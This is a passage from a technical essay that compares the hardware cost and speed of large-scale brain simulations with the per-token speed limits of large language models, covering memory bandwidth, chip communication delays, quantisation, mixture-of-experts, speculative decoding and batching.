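Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. Their model represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch with a natural density of neurons and synapses, and its activity resembles that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest. Each area ran on its own V100, a 2017 Nvidia graphics processor, because the V100's memory could not hold two areas. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the real-time factor averaged 15, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

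The paper's main advance was building the network faster. Before a simulation starts, the program has to create every synapse and work out which machines need to receive each neuron's impulses. The new method does this in the graphics processors' own memory, without neighbouring processors having to communicate, and cut the building time from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation itself barely sped up, since the old version already had a factor of 16.

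The same team also ran a random network on up to 1,024 A100s of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The largest version had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, with 11,250 inputs per neuron. The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so everything beyond that size is an estimate. For the estimates, four processors built their share of a much larger network as if thousands of others were present, but no impulses travelled through it. The test shows how much memory the network needs and how long it takes to build, but not how fast it would run.

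On this basis, Golosio and colleagues estimate that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about a tenth of those in the human cortex. They also expect JUPITER, a German supercomputer, to fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which is less than a third of the cortex's synapses by their count. According to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), JUPITER is now in use with 5,884 nodes and ranked fifth among supercomputers in June 2026. With four processors per node, each JUPITER processor would hold about 4.2 billion synapses, compared with 2.5 billion on each of Leonardo's.

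These estimates suggest that real simulators need much more memory than one byte per synapse. Leonardo's processors have 64 gigabytes each, or about 25 bytes for each synapse they held, which is close to the 29 bytes implied by the LessWrong engineer's figures. Some of this memory stores lists of which neurons have connections on which machines.

### A small piece of cortex that runs faster than real time

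Simulating small networks in real time is no longer difficult. The standard test is a 2014 model, called a microcircuit, of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with around 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. At first, each simulated second took several minutes to run. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results since then, some of which appear below.

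| System | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 24 ordinary processors | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| One V100 | 2018 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Four ordinary processors | 2022 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 2022 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
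| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine, meaning its hardware imitates some features of a brain. It has thousands of small processor cores and a network that can send one short message to many of them at once, which suits neural impulses well. Although its chips use a manufacturing process from the early 2000s, it reached real time before the graphics processors did. The fastest result comes from reconfigurable chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. Thirty-five of these chips, connected by a custom network, ran the microcircuit 20 times faster than real time.

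BrainScaleS gives every neuron its own analogue circuit, in which voltages change much as they do in a cell. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but only a reduced version of the microcircuit currently fits on it.

A simulation with an average real-time factor of 1 can still finish some steps late. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) separates "true" real time, in which the machine finishes every step on schedule, from "mean" real time, in which only the total run time has to match the simulated time. The microcircuit's activity varies, so the machine has many more impulses to deliver in some steps than in others. A researcher who only studies the results can accept a few late steps, but they would delay the responses of a network connected to a camera or a limb.

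### Why large networks fall behind

Large networks may be easier to simulate for their size. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) treats the microcircuit as an upper limit on difficulty, because larger networks are less densely connected. A neuron has several thousand synapses whether the network has 100,000 neurons or 86 billion, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

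Feng and colleagues' results support this as long as the machine grows with the network. The team simulated anything from less than 1% of the brain on 144 nodes to the whole brain on 18,432, and the computing time changed by only about 2%, though the time spent waiting for messages rose somewhat more. Growing the machine and the network together keeps the speed about the same, so to speed up a simulation, each node has to handle less of the network.

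One graphics processor can hold the whole microcircuit, so no impulse has to cross a network. At four bytes each, the running totals of its 100,000 neurons take up 0.4 megabytes, which fits easily in on-chip memory. In the macaque model, each V100 holds roughly one microcircuit and has to exchange impulses with 31 others. A single V100 took 1.8 times as long as real time to run the microcircuit, while the 32 together took 15 times as long as real time to run the macaque model. Each macaque area has somewhat more synapses than the microcircuit, and the two results used different software, but part of the slowdown must come from communication and waiting.

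The delay of a single message is too short to prevent a simulation from running in real time, but it matters for running the microcircuit 100 times faster, because each 0.1-millisecond step must then finish in one microsecond. A modern network link has a latency of about half a microsecond, according to Senk and colleagues, and starting a piece of work on a graphics processor takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One popular simulator starts work on the processor four times per step, which limits it to about ten times real time.

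The number of messages slows simulations of large networks. If a process on LineShine contacted its roughly 19,000 destinations separately and needed a tenth of a microsecond for each, one round would take 1.9 milliseconds, or 19 simulation steps. Feng and colleagues' method of grouping messages made their whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software, partly because machines no longer received impulses they didn't use. The Fudan team sends impulses between groups of graphics processors through a few intermediaries, which reduces the number of connections to roughly the square root of what it would otherwise be.

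Uneven wiring makes processors wait longer. In the Fudan model, some regions have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. If one processor has more impulses to handle than the rest, the rest must wait until it finishes. Assigning neurons to processors more carefully halved the traffic on the busiest connection, but the load was still uneven.

Adding more machines brings diminishing returns. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 gave 93% of the ideal speed-up. Going from 2,304 to 18,432 gave only 71%, because the machines had too little computing to do while messages were in transit. Doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation about 1.5 times as fast.

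The microcircuit produces about 0.96 billion synaptic events per simulated second. An RTX 4090 simulates that second in 0.27 seconds, so it handles about 3.5 billion events a second. A brain-scale network whose neurons fire once a second produces 10¹⁴ events a second, so running it in real time would take about 28,000 such cards if exchanging impulses between them took no time. JUPITER has nearly 24,000 processors, so each would have to handle 4.2 billion events a second while communicating with all the others. Fudan's older processors each handled only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, depending on how the synapses are counted. Real time at brain scale therefore seems possible with about as many chips as the largest machines have, but only if the software loses little time to communication.

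Power is another obstacle. Processing 10¹⁴ events a second would take 4.8 megawatts at the 0.048 microjoules per event that neuroAIx achieved. Senk and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules per event for real brains, which is about 2 to 76 watts at the same rate.

Wiring can affect simulation speed more than the number of neurons does. In 2019 researchers ran a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum slightly faster than real time on a Japanese machine with 1,280 processors. It had about 240 times as many neurons as the macaque model, but the cerebellum has a regular, repetitive structure, and its neurons average fewer than a hundred synapses each.

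### What the cost of copying a brain says about AI

If a simulation at this level of detail could think like a person, the computing resources it needed would be an upper bound on what human-level AI requires, since a machine that doesn't copy the brain might need far less. The real-time factor of 65 therefore describes only how one brain model ran on one machine, and human-level AI wouldn't necessarily run 65 times slower than real time.

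Even the upper bound depends on whether these simulations include everything that matters, and none of them thinks. The Digital Brain's simulation of a resting brain had an average correlation of 0.93 with the scanner signals that Lu and colleagues fitted it to. They also tested it on a task in which a person rated pictures. They gave the model input inferred from scans of the person's visual cortex, not the pictures themselves, and used a statistical model trained on the person's brain activity to turn the simulated activity into ratings. These correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. A copy that could do the task by itself might need more detailed neurons, more synapses or both, so its hardware requirements could be higher than any figure here.

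Learning would require more computing resources. Neither the Digital Brain nor the model on LineShine changes its synapses as it runs, and Senk and colleagues say that even the best simulators can't yet be used to study learning in networks much larger than the microcircuit. Fixed, random synapses also let a program recompute the wiring instead of storing it, which reduced Feng and colleagues' memory use to 22% in one test. No simple rule would reproduce a brain's synapses, because they reflect what it has learned.

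There is also some evidence that the simulations include more detail than they need. Senk and colleagues report that the microcircuit's standard activity measures stay the same if every synapse between two groups of neurons is set to the average strength for that pair of groups. A theory that doesn't represent individual neurons can predict the main measures. But these measures only describe how often neurons fire and how closely their activity is related. Averaging the synapses of a trained network would probably erase most of what it had learned, so this result doesn't show how little memory a human-level AI could need.

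## What sets the top speed of a large language model

Brain simulations lose time to scattered memory reads and to exchanging impulses between chips. Large language models mostly avoid scattered reads, but their chips still have to exchange results. Language models also do intellectual work, which no brain simulation does yet, so their speed is more direct evidence of what human-level AI would need.

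### Why each token means reading the model again

A language model is a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-405B has 126. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of parameters, called matrices, and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. It can't start on the next token early, because each token depends on the ones before it.

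A chip has to read nearly all of a large model's parameters from main memory for each token, because its cache is too small to hold them. At one byte per parameter, a single layer of Llama-405B takes up about 3.2 gigabytes, while an H100 has 50 megabytes of on-chip cache. The chip uses each parameter once and then overwrites it to make room for others. *Weight Placement Is Not Enough* (2026) measured memory reads on an Intel server and found that, for each token, the server read 92 to 103% of the combined size of the parameters and the stored context. In the same tests, a model of about half a gigabyte was small enough to run almost entirely from the cache of a newer server.

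The stored context is called the key-value cache. For every earlier token, each layer keeps "keys", which are used to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and "values", which hold the information that later tokens can use. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it normally reads the whole cache each time. Llama-405B has 126 layers and keeps eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, each with 128 numbers. At one byte per number, that makes 2 × 8 × 128 × 126, or about 258,000 bytes per token. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes, about a twelfth as much as the parameters.

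These reads are streaming, because the program goes through the layers and matrices in the same order for every token and can request the data well ahead. A parameter's position in a matrix determines which numbers it connects, so unlike a brain simulation, the program needs no addresses, and it uses every byte it fetches. Some models divide their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. The program can't know in advance which experts it will need, but each one is so large (tens of megabytes in DeepSeek-V3) that the program reads a long run of consecutive data after each jump.

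### The time per token

The time a machine needs for one token, when it serves a single user, is roughly:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) + synchronisation delay

- **Arithmetic time** is the number of operations divided by the operations the chips can do per second. Each active parameter takes about two operations.
- **Bytes read** are the active parameters, times the bytes each one takes up, plus the key-value cache.
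- **Synchronisation delay** is the time the chips spend waiting to exchange partial results. It is zero on a single chip.

The formula takes the larger of the first two times because a chip can do arithmetic on some parameters while it fetches the next. For a single user, reading almost always takes longer than arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each on an A100. Reading 14 gigabytes at 2,039 gigabytes a second takes about 7 milliseconds, which allows about 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond and on its own would allow more than 20,000 tokens a second.

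Patel and Singh also divide memory bandwidth by model size, for a model with 8 billion four-bit parameters. They get an upper limit of 838 tokens a second on an H100 and 19 on a high-end phone.

Larger models need several chips. To speed up the reply to one user, engineers usually divide every matrix among the chips, so that all of them read at once. Each chip then has only part of each result, and the chips have to add their parts together before they can continue. They do this several times per layer:

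synchronisation delay = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange

In Llama-405B, the results that pass from layer to layer are a list of 16,384 numbers, which a fast link can send in well under a microsecond. Most of the delay comes from starting the exchange and waiting for the slowest chip. Waiting can matter even inside one server. In *Weight Placement Is Not Enough*, processor cores running a small model from cache spent 39 to 48% of their time waiting for one another.

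### NVIDIA's estimate of the limits

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) uses a version of this formula to estimate how fast well-designed hardware could run large models. Its model, LIMINAL, assumes one byte per parameter, memory that always delivers data in time, and no software delays. Each layer requires three exchanges between chips, which take 0.2 microseconds each in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds each in a group of more than 16.

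Their basic chip has HBM3-class memory, with 96 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The table below shows their speeds for Llama-405B with a context of about 4,000 tokens. The division into reading and waiting follows from their assumptions. (The speeds match if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes, which is 10% more than a trillion.)

| Chips | Reading | Waiting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
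| 8 | 11.5 ms | 0.08 ms | 86 |
| 32 | 2.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 290 |
| 128 | 0.72 ms | 0.57 ms | 776 |

Using sixteen times as many chips makes the model nine times as fast. When the model runs on 128 chips, they spend 44% of the time waiting. A context of 128,000 tokens only reduces the speed from 776 to 743 tokens per second.

Faster memory helps less once waiting takes up so much of the time. Davies and colleagues also consider a chip with 3D-stacked DRAM that would deliver 30 terabytes a second. By the formula, 128 of these chips would run Llama-405B at about 1,500 tokens a second, so 7.5 times the bandwidth only doubles the speed. If each exchange also took 0.2 microseconds instead of 1.5, the speed would rise to about 5,800 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that exchanges have to take around one microsecond, or much of the extra bandwidth is wasted.

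A large group of chips can still be faster than a small one when exchanges are slow. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, 128 of the HBM3-class chips would generate about 220 tokens a second, compared with 86 for eight chips that exchange results almost instantly. Davies and colleagues present this as a challenge to the usual advice to keep groups small.

They conclude that hardware could reach more than 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. At 10,000 tokens a second, the chips have 100 microseconds for each token. By the formula, the 378 exchanges that Llama-405B needs per token would take about 98 of those microseconds at 0.26 microseconds each, leaving almost no time to read memory.

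These speeds are meant as upper limits, and real machines are slower. Davies and colleagues compared LIMINAL with a more detailed simulation of a commercial chip, which gave 44 to 64% of the predicted speeds. The shortfall can be larger for a single user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its rated bandwidth. LIMINAL is probably too pessimistic about DeepSeek-V3, however, because it counts all 671 billion parameters as read for every token, although the model uses only eight of the 256 experts it can choose from in most layers. This is why LIMINAL predicts a lower speed for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips, 661 tokens a second, than for Llama-405B.

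### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

In LIMINAL, an exchange among 128 chips takes no longer than one among 17. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, written at the research group Epoch, drops this assumption. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the chips form a grid, and each exchange involves one row or column of it. With N chips in total, a row has about √N. The partial results go round the row twice, at about one microsecond per step, and each layer needs four exchanges:

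time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes read ÷ (N × bandwidth per chip)

Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the waiting time, so at some point the total starts to rise. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and takes up 350 gigabytes, the total is lowest with 42 H100s.

| H100s | Reading | Waiting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.6 ms | 1.8 ms | 88 |
| 42 | 2.5 ms | 4.2 ms | 148 |
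| 170 | 0.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 101 |

Even with the number of chips that gives the highest speed, the chips spend more time waiting than reading memory. The same method gives a top speed of 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B (on 11 H100s), 234 for Llama 3 70B (on 26) and 86 for Google's PaLM-540B (on 79). Erdil compared these limits with commercial services in 2024. The fastest services on NVIDIA hardware reached roughly half the limit, running Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second and the 70B version at about 150.

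If engineers always choose the best number of chips, the time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens it by about 20%. Groq's chips provide some evidence for this. They have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, so by this rule they should be about 2.9 times as fast. In Erdil's data, Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA chips.

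Model size matters a little more than bandwidth, because larger models usually have more layers and so need more exchanges. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. The best times Google engineers reported for PaLM models fit this well. The 8-billion-parameter model took 4 milliseconds per token and the 540-billion-parameter model took 32, while the rule predicts 33.

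Erdil's full model uses more realistic delays, taken from NVIDIA's communication software. Starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds another 10 microseconds. The full model also assumes that a small language model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once, which roughly doubles the speed. Even so, Llama-405B reaches at most 122 tokens a second, on 48 H100s.

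### Why the two estimates differ

LIMINAL's 776 tokens a second for Llama-405B is more than six times Erdil's 122. Only a small part of the difference comes from the chips, since the H100 has nearly as much bandwidth as the chip in LIMINAL. Most of it comes from the time per exchange. Erdil's figures for 48 H100s in six servers imply about 22 microseconds per exchange, compared with 1.5 in LIMINAL. With 22 microseconds per exchange, LIMINAL's speed for 128 chips falls from 776 tokens a second to about 110.

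Each delay is reasonable for its purpose. Davies and colleagues wanted to know what future machines could do, so they used a short delay that other kinds of hardware had already achieved. Erdil wanted to know what a company could get from H100s with standard software. So 776 is better read as a target for engineers, and 122 as a limit on ordinary practice at the time.

Engineers might also save some time by fetching the next parameters while the chips wait for an exchange to finish. Erdil notes that 35 H100s together have enough cache for a whole layer of Llama 2 70B, so a larger group could overlap most of its reading and waiting. Neither model includes this overlap, so in this respect both slightly underestimate the top speed.

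### A brain-scale language model

Suppose a language model had 100 trillion parameters of one byte each and used all of them for every token. Davies and colleagues describe an HBM4-class chip with 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 18 terabytes a second. Holding the model's 100 terabytes would take about 520 of these chips. Each chip would need 192 gigabytes ÷ 18 terabytes a second, or about 11 milliseconds, to read its memory once, so the machine could write at most about 94 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take about 0.2 milliseconds.

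To add a delay, we need to guess the number of layers. Erdil suggests it grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters. Scaling up from Llama-405B's 126 layers gives about 500. The result depends heavily on whose delay estimates we use.

| Assumptions | Reading | Waiting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10.7 ms | 0 | 94 |
| LIMINAL's delay, all chips share every layer | 10.7 ms | 2.3 ms | 77 |
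| LIMINAL's delay, 128 chips share each layer | 43 ms | 2.3 ms | 22 |
| Erdil's simple model, all chips share every layer | 10.7 ms | 87 ms | 10 |

The third row accounts for LIMINAL's limit of 128 chips per layer. Under that limit, each group of chips would hold different layers, and only one group at a time would read for a single user, so reading would take four times as long.

In Erdil's simple model, the fastest machine would have only about 200 chips, but these could hold less than half of the parameters, so the builder has to use more chips than is best for speed. Doubling the 520 chips would raise the speed in the second row from 77 to about 130 tokens a second, but lower the speed in the last row from 10 to about 8. Fetching parameters during the waiting time wouldn't help much, because each chip's share of a layer would be nearly 400 megabytes, far more than an H100's cache can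 hold.

People speak at three to four tokens a second, so even the slowest of these machines could write about three times as fast as a person talks. Premise 3 therefore fails for a brain-scale model that only has to speak in real time, if "affordable" covers about 520 data-centre chips. But a thousand tokens of private reasoning would delay a reply by 11 seconds at 94 tokens a second, and by more than a minute and a half at 10.

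These figures leave out the key-value cache and software delays, so a real machine would probably be slower. But a model that used only some of its parameters for each token could be much faster.

### Whether a token is like a moment of thought

Producing a token is in some ways like one moment of human thought, because the model uses its stored knowledge to work out one result, and the next step depends on that result. At 94 tokens a second, a step takes about 11 milliseconds. At 10 tokens a second, it takes about 100 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a person needs to recognise an image.

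A language model that uses all its parameters reads each one once per token (a word or part of a word), while a brain uses each synapse only about once a second. By this measure, a token corresponds to one second of brain activity, and a brain-scale model that wrote 94 tokens a second would use its connections 94 times as often as a brain does. A language model can therefore need far more memory bandwidth than a brain with the same number of connections.

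Language models and brains also differ in how many steps must happen in order. By Erdil's count, Llama-405B does about 500 matrix multiplications in sequence for every token, while only about 200 neurons can fire in sequence in a fifth of a second. A single token might therefore take as many sequential steps as half a second of human thought, though a matrix multiplication and a neuron firing are hardly equivalent.

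The amount of processing per token also depends on the model's design. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) studies "looped" models, which run through the same layers several times before producing each token and reread the parameters each time. One of them, Ouro, has only 2.6 billion parameters but applies 192 layers per token. Such a model may do more processing per token than an ordinary model of the same size, but produce fewer tokens per second.

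Engineers can instead fix a length of time and count how many tokens fit into it. *RUBATO* (2026) does this for models that listen and talk at the same time. These models process sound in short slices and can use spare time within each slice to write private "thinking" tokens. The number of thinking tokens that fit in a slice depends on the model's size, the slice's length, the software and the hardware. *RUBATO* tests values from 1 to 32, which cover most current graphics processors. The same model could therefore do several times as much thinking per slice on a better chip.

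### How fast leading models write in late 2026

Leading models mostly write 45 to 80 tokens a second on standard services, about 12 to 25 times as fast as people speak. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports 45 to 49 tokens a second for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1 Release* reports 62 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also from September. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 53 for Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Google's mid-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash is much faster, at 204 tokens a second according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

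Special hardware can make these speeds much higher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers for a limited group of customers. In 2025, Cerebras announced a speed of 3,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has less than a third as many parameters as Llama-405B.

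The user may still wait a long time for an answer. On OpenAI's service, GPT-6 Astra takes about 3 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest reasoning setting and 200 seconds at the highest, according to Artificial Analysis. At 45 tokens a second, the model could generate about 9,000 tokens in 200 seconds. So at its highest setting it can't hold a conversation in real time.

Most services could run their models faster by spending more. *Human-Less LLM Serving* says that services for people typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. Serving many users at once makes each token cheaper but slower. When Erdil's model is set to balance speed against price the way customers seem to want, the speed for Llama-405B falls from 122 to 61 tokens a second, close to the speeds of today's leading models.

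A model's size is therefore hard to infer from its speed. An earlier Korean version of the GPT-6 Astra page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, shows 71 tokens a second for the same model, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5 runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that Claude Fable 5 "feels big", partly because of its speed and cost, but this is only an impression.

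DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception, because its size is public. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, writing 78 tokens a second for one user requires 3.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, slightly more than a single H100 has. But it takes 20 H100s to hold the whole model, and their combined bandwidth would allow nearly 1,400 tokens a second if there were no delays. Memory bandwidth alone therefore doesn't explain the speed customers get.

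A brain-scale model would have about 60 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If it used all of them for every token, it would have to read about 2,000 times as much data per token.

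## Ways to move less data or move it faster

A model that reads 100 terabytes for every token will always be expensive to run. Engineers can avoid much of this reading by storing parameters more compactly, reading only a fraction of them for each token, or generating several tokens per read. Chip designers can put the memory closer to the arithmetic units. All of these methods can make a single AI think faster, unlike batching, which saves the most money.

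### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit parameters and then quantise them, which means rounding the parameters to a coarser scale. A four-bit parameter can take only 16 values (multiplied by a scaling factor that a group of parameters shares). The chip then reads about a quarter as many bytes per token, so if reading takes up nearly all the time, the model runs almost four times as fast. It also fits on a quarter as many chips.

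Compressing a model's parameters to as few as about four bits each reduces quality only slightly. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that can compress a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits per parameter in a few hours of GPU time, with minimal loss of accuracy. Another method, AWQ, protects the few parameters that multiply the largest signals. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the four-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra 47.7 points on its intelligence index and another version 48.2.

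Rounding further reduces quality more. Taalas, a Canadian chip company, mixed three-bit and six-bit parameters in its first product, and co-founder Ljubisa Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that quality suffered somewhat. Quantisation can therefore probably shrink the data by only about a factor of two from the one byte per connection assumed so far. At four bits, 100 trillion parameters take up 50 terabytes, which would fit on about 174 Rubins instead of 350.

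### Reading only part of the model

Mixture-of-experts models save much more reading. In each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for the current token and picks a few, and the chip reads only those. Mixtral 8×7B, an early example, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 550 billion and uses 55 billion. According to Artificial Analysis, one provider serves Nemotron at over 400 tokens a second, slightly faster than the usual speed of gpt-oss-120B, a model less than a quarter of its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses an even smaller share of its parameters, about one in 33.

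A mixture-of-experts model needs less memory bandwidth than an ordinary model of the same size, but just as much capacity. All its experts have to stay in fast memory because the next token may need any of them.

Patel and Singh warn that choosing experts at run time makes memory access irregular, which general-purpose chips handle poorly. For a single user, this slows reading only slightly if the experts are large. An H100 takes about 12 microseconds to read a 40-megabyte expert, and waiting for the first block to arrive adds about half a microsecond, or 4%. The brain is also selective, but it selects individual neurons. Mixture-of-experts models show that a system can be selective without scattered reads if its knowledge can be sorted into large blocks.

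### Several tokens from one read

A language model must finish one token before starting the next, but it can check several proposed tokens at once. In drafting, usually called speculative decoding, a small model quickly writes the next few tokens. The large model then reads its parameters once and computes what it would have written at each position. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. Patel and Singh note that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

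The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token. If it accepts each with probability *a*, and the small model drafts *k* at a time, the average number of tokens from one read is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average if the acceptance rate is 80%, but only 1.9 if it is 50%. Drafting therefore works best on predictable text. For a single user, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise sit idle, but the small model takes some time and memory. NVIDIA proposes running the small model on separate SRAM chips while GPUs check its drafts.

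With a mixture-of-experts model, the drafted tokens may also need different experts, so each check can require more reading. Drafting still has an advantage over the other two methods because it spreads both the reading and the synchronisation delay over several tokens.

The table below shows the cumulative effect of adding these methods one at a time to the brain-scale model on about 520 HBM4-class chips. It uses both earlier estimates of the synchronisation delay, 2.3 milliseconds (from Davies and colleagues) and 87 milliseconds (from Erdil's simple model). The last row assumes four drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, allows for each check reading five times as much data, and ignores the time the small model takes to draft the tokens.

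| Method added | Reading per pass | Tokens per second, short delay | Tokens per second, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one byte, all parameters) | 10.7 ms | 77 | 10 |
| Four bits per parameter | 5.3 ms | 130 | 11 |
| One parameter in 33 per token | 0.16 ms | 410 | 11 |
| Drafting | 0.8 ms | 1,080 | 38 |

With the short delay, the three methods together make the model 14 times as fast. With the long delay, the chips spend about 90% of their time waiting for one another from the start, so reading less data hardly helps. Nearly all of the gain then comes from drafting.

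### Sharing each read among many users

In 2023 Erdil argued that memory bandwidth gives large AI providers strong economies of scale. Erdil's example was a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters on 20 H100s, each holding a twentieth of every layer. To generate one token for one user, the chips spend about 0.05 milliseconds on arithmetic and 27 milliseconds reading parameters from memory, so they use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. If they serve 100 users at the same time, they read each parameter once and apply it to all 100 tokens, which raises utilization to about 20%.

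Extending the example shows what each user gets out of it. The figures leave out synchronisation delays and the key-value cache.

| Users sharing each read | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 ms | 0.05 ms | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 27 ms | 5.3 ms | 37.5 | 3,750 | 1/100 |
| 500 | 27 ms | 27 ms | 37.5 | 18,750 | 1/500 |
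| 1,000 | 27 ms | 53 ms | 18.8 | 18,750 | 1/500 |

Each added user lowers the cost per token without slowing the others, up to 500 users. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, so adding users slows everyone down and no longer lowers the cost. Sharing the machine never gets a user tokens faster than having it to themselves.

Erdil estimated that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to use the hardware well. If each customer is active for ten minutes a day, the provider needs at least 144,000 customers, and perhaps close to a million to keep the service fast around the clock. Based on the table, half as many would be enough, because each parameter takes two operations instead of one. Either way, someone who runs a large model alone may pay hundreds of times as much per token as a big provider.

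Commenters replying to Erdil mostly accepted the calculation and discussed how long the imbalance would last. One cited a report that OpenAI was already running batches of more than 4,000 on groups of 128 GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model sends different users' tokens to different experts, so each expert in that system processed only about 500 tokens at a time. Such models therefore need larger batches to save as much data movement. Others suggested quantisation, which would ease the problem somewhat, or computing inside memory, though one commenter expected it to be another decade before that field settled on a standard technology.

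The key-value cache also limits the savings, because each user has their own. In Llama-405B, reading the caches of about twelve users with 128,000-token contexts moves as much data as reading the parameters. With 100 such users, each would get tokens about nine times more slowly than a single user would, and total output would rise only elevenfold.

In its benchmark results, NVIDIA reports up to 60,000 tokens a second from one B200 across all users, but a best speed of 1,000 a second for an individual user. The larger number is a poor guide to how fast one mind could think, but it matters to a customer who can divide a job among hundreds of copies of a model, because the copies can share memory reads just as separate users do.

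Erdil contrasted GPUs with the brain, which serves a single user at a reasonable speed on about a thirtieth of an H100's power, and inferred that the brain does not have the GPU's imbalance between bandwidth and arithmetic.

That seems right, because a brain does little arithmetic per connection and does it where the connection is stored. Reading speed doesn't explain it, since an H100 can read its whole memory about 42 times as often as a brain uses its synapses. The brain's advantages over the chip are its enormous capacity, low power and ability to use scattered connections without penalty.

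### Memory on the processor's own chip

SRAM makes a chip's layout more like the brain's, because each piece of memory sits next to the circuits that use it. NVIDIA now sells racks of 256 Groq 3 chips, which together hold 128 gigabytes of SRAM and read it at 40 petabytes a second.

Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on this system, running Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, with a 100,000-token context. StorageReview points out that this figure came from a private, prerelease system, while the competing figures came from live services. Those services may have been handling other customers' requests at the same time.

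At one byte per parameter, the rack could read the whole model in less than a microsecond if all its chips read at once, but generating each token takes about 290 microseconds. Most of that time must go to sequential steps and to passing results between chips, so memory bandwidth is practically no longer the limit for a model this small.

NVIDIA has therefore concentrated on reducing the delay. Two chips normally exchange several messages before sending data, to agree on a link and confirm that both are ready. NVIDIA says the Groq software plans every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the program starts, so a chip can send a result as soon as it is computed. The chip also sends results in 320-byte pieces while the rest of the multiplication is still running.

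The same system reached a median of 4,767 tokens a second on coding questions, and more than 5,500 on a fifth of them. A machine that follows a fixed schedule shouldn't vary so much from task to task, so drafting probably accounts for part of these speeds.

Qualcomm, which is developing a competing design, argues in *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* that SRAM alone suits only data of a fixed size, not the growing key-value cache. The measurements don't support this claim at moderate context lengths. The Groq system ran at 3,382 tokens a second with a context of 10,000 tokens, and at practically the same speed with 100,000.

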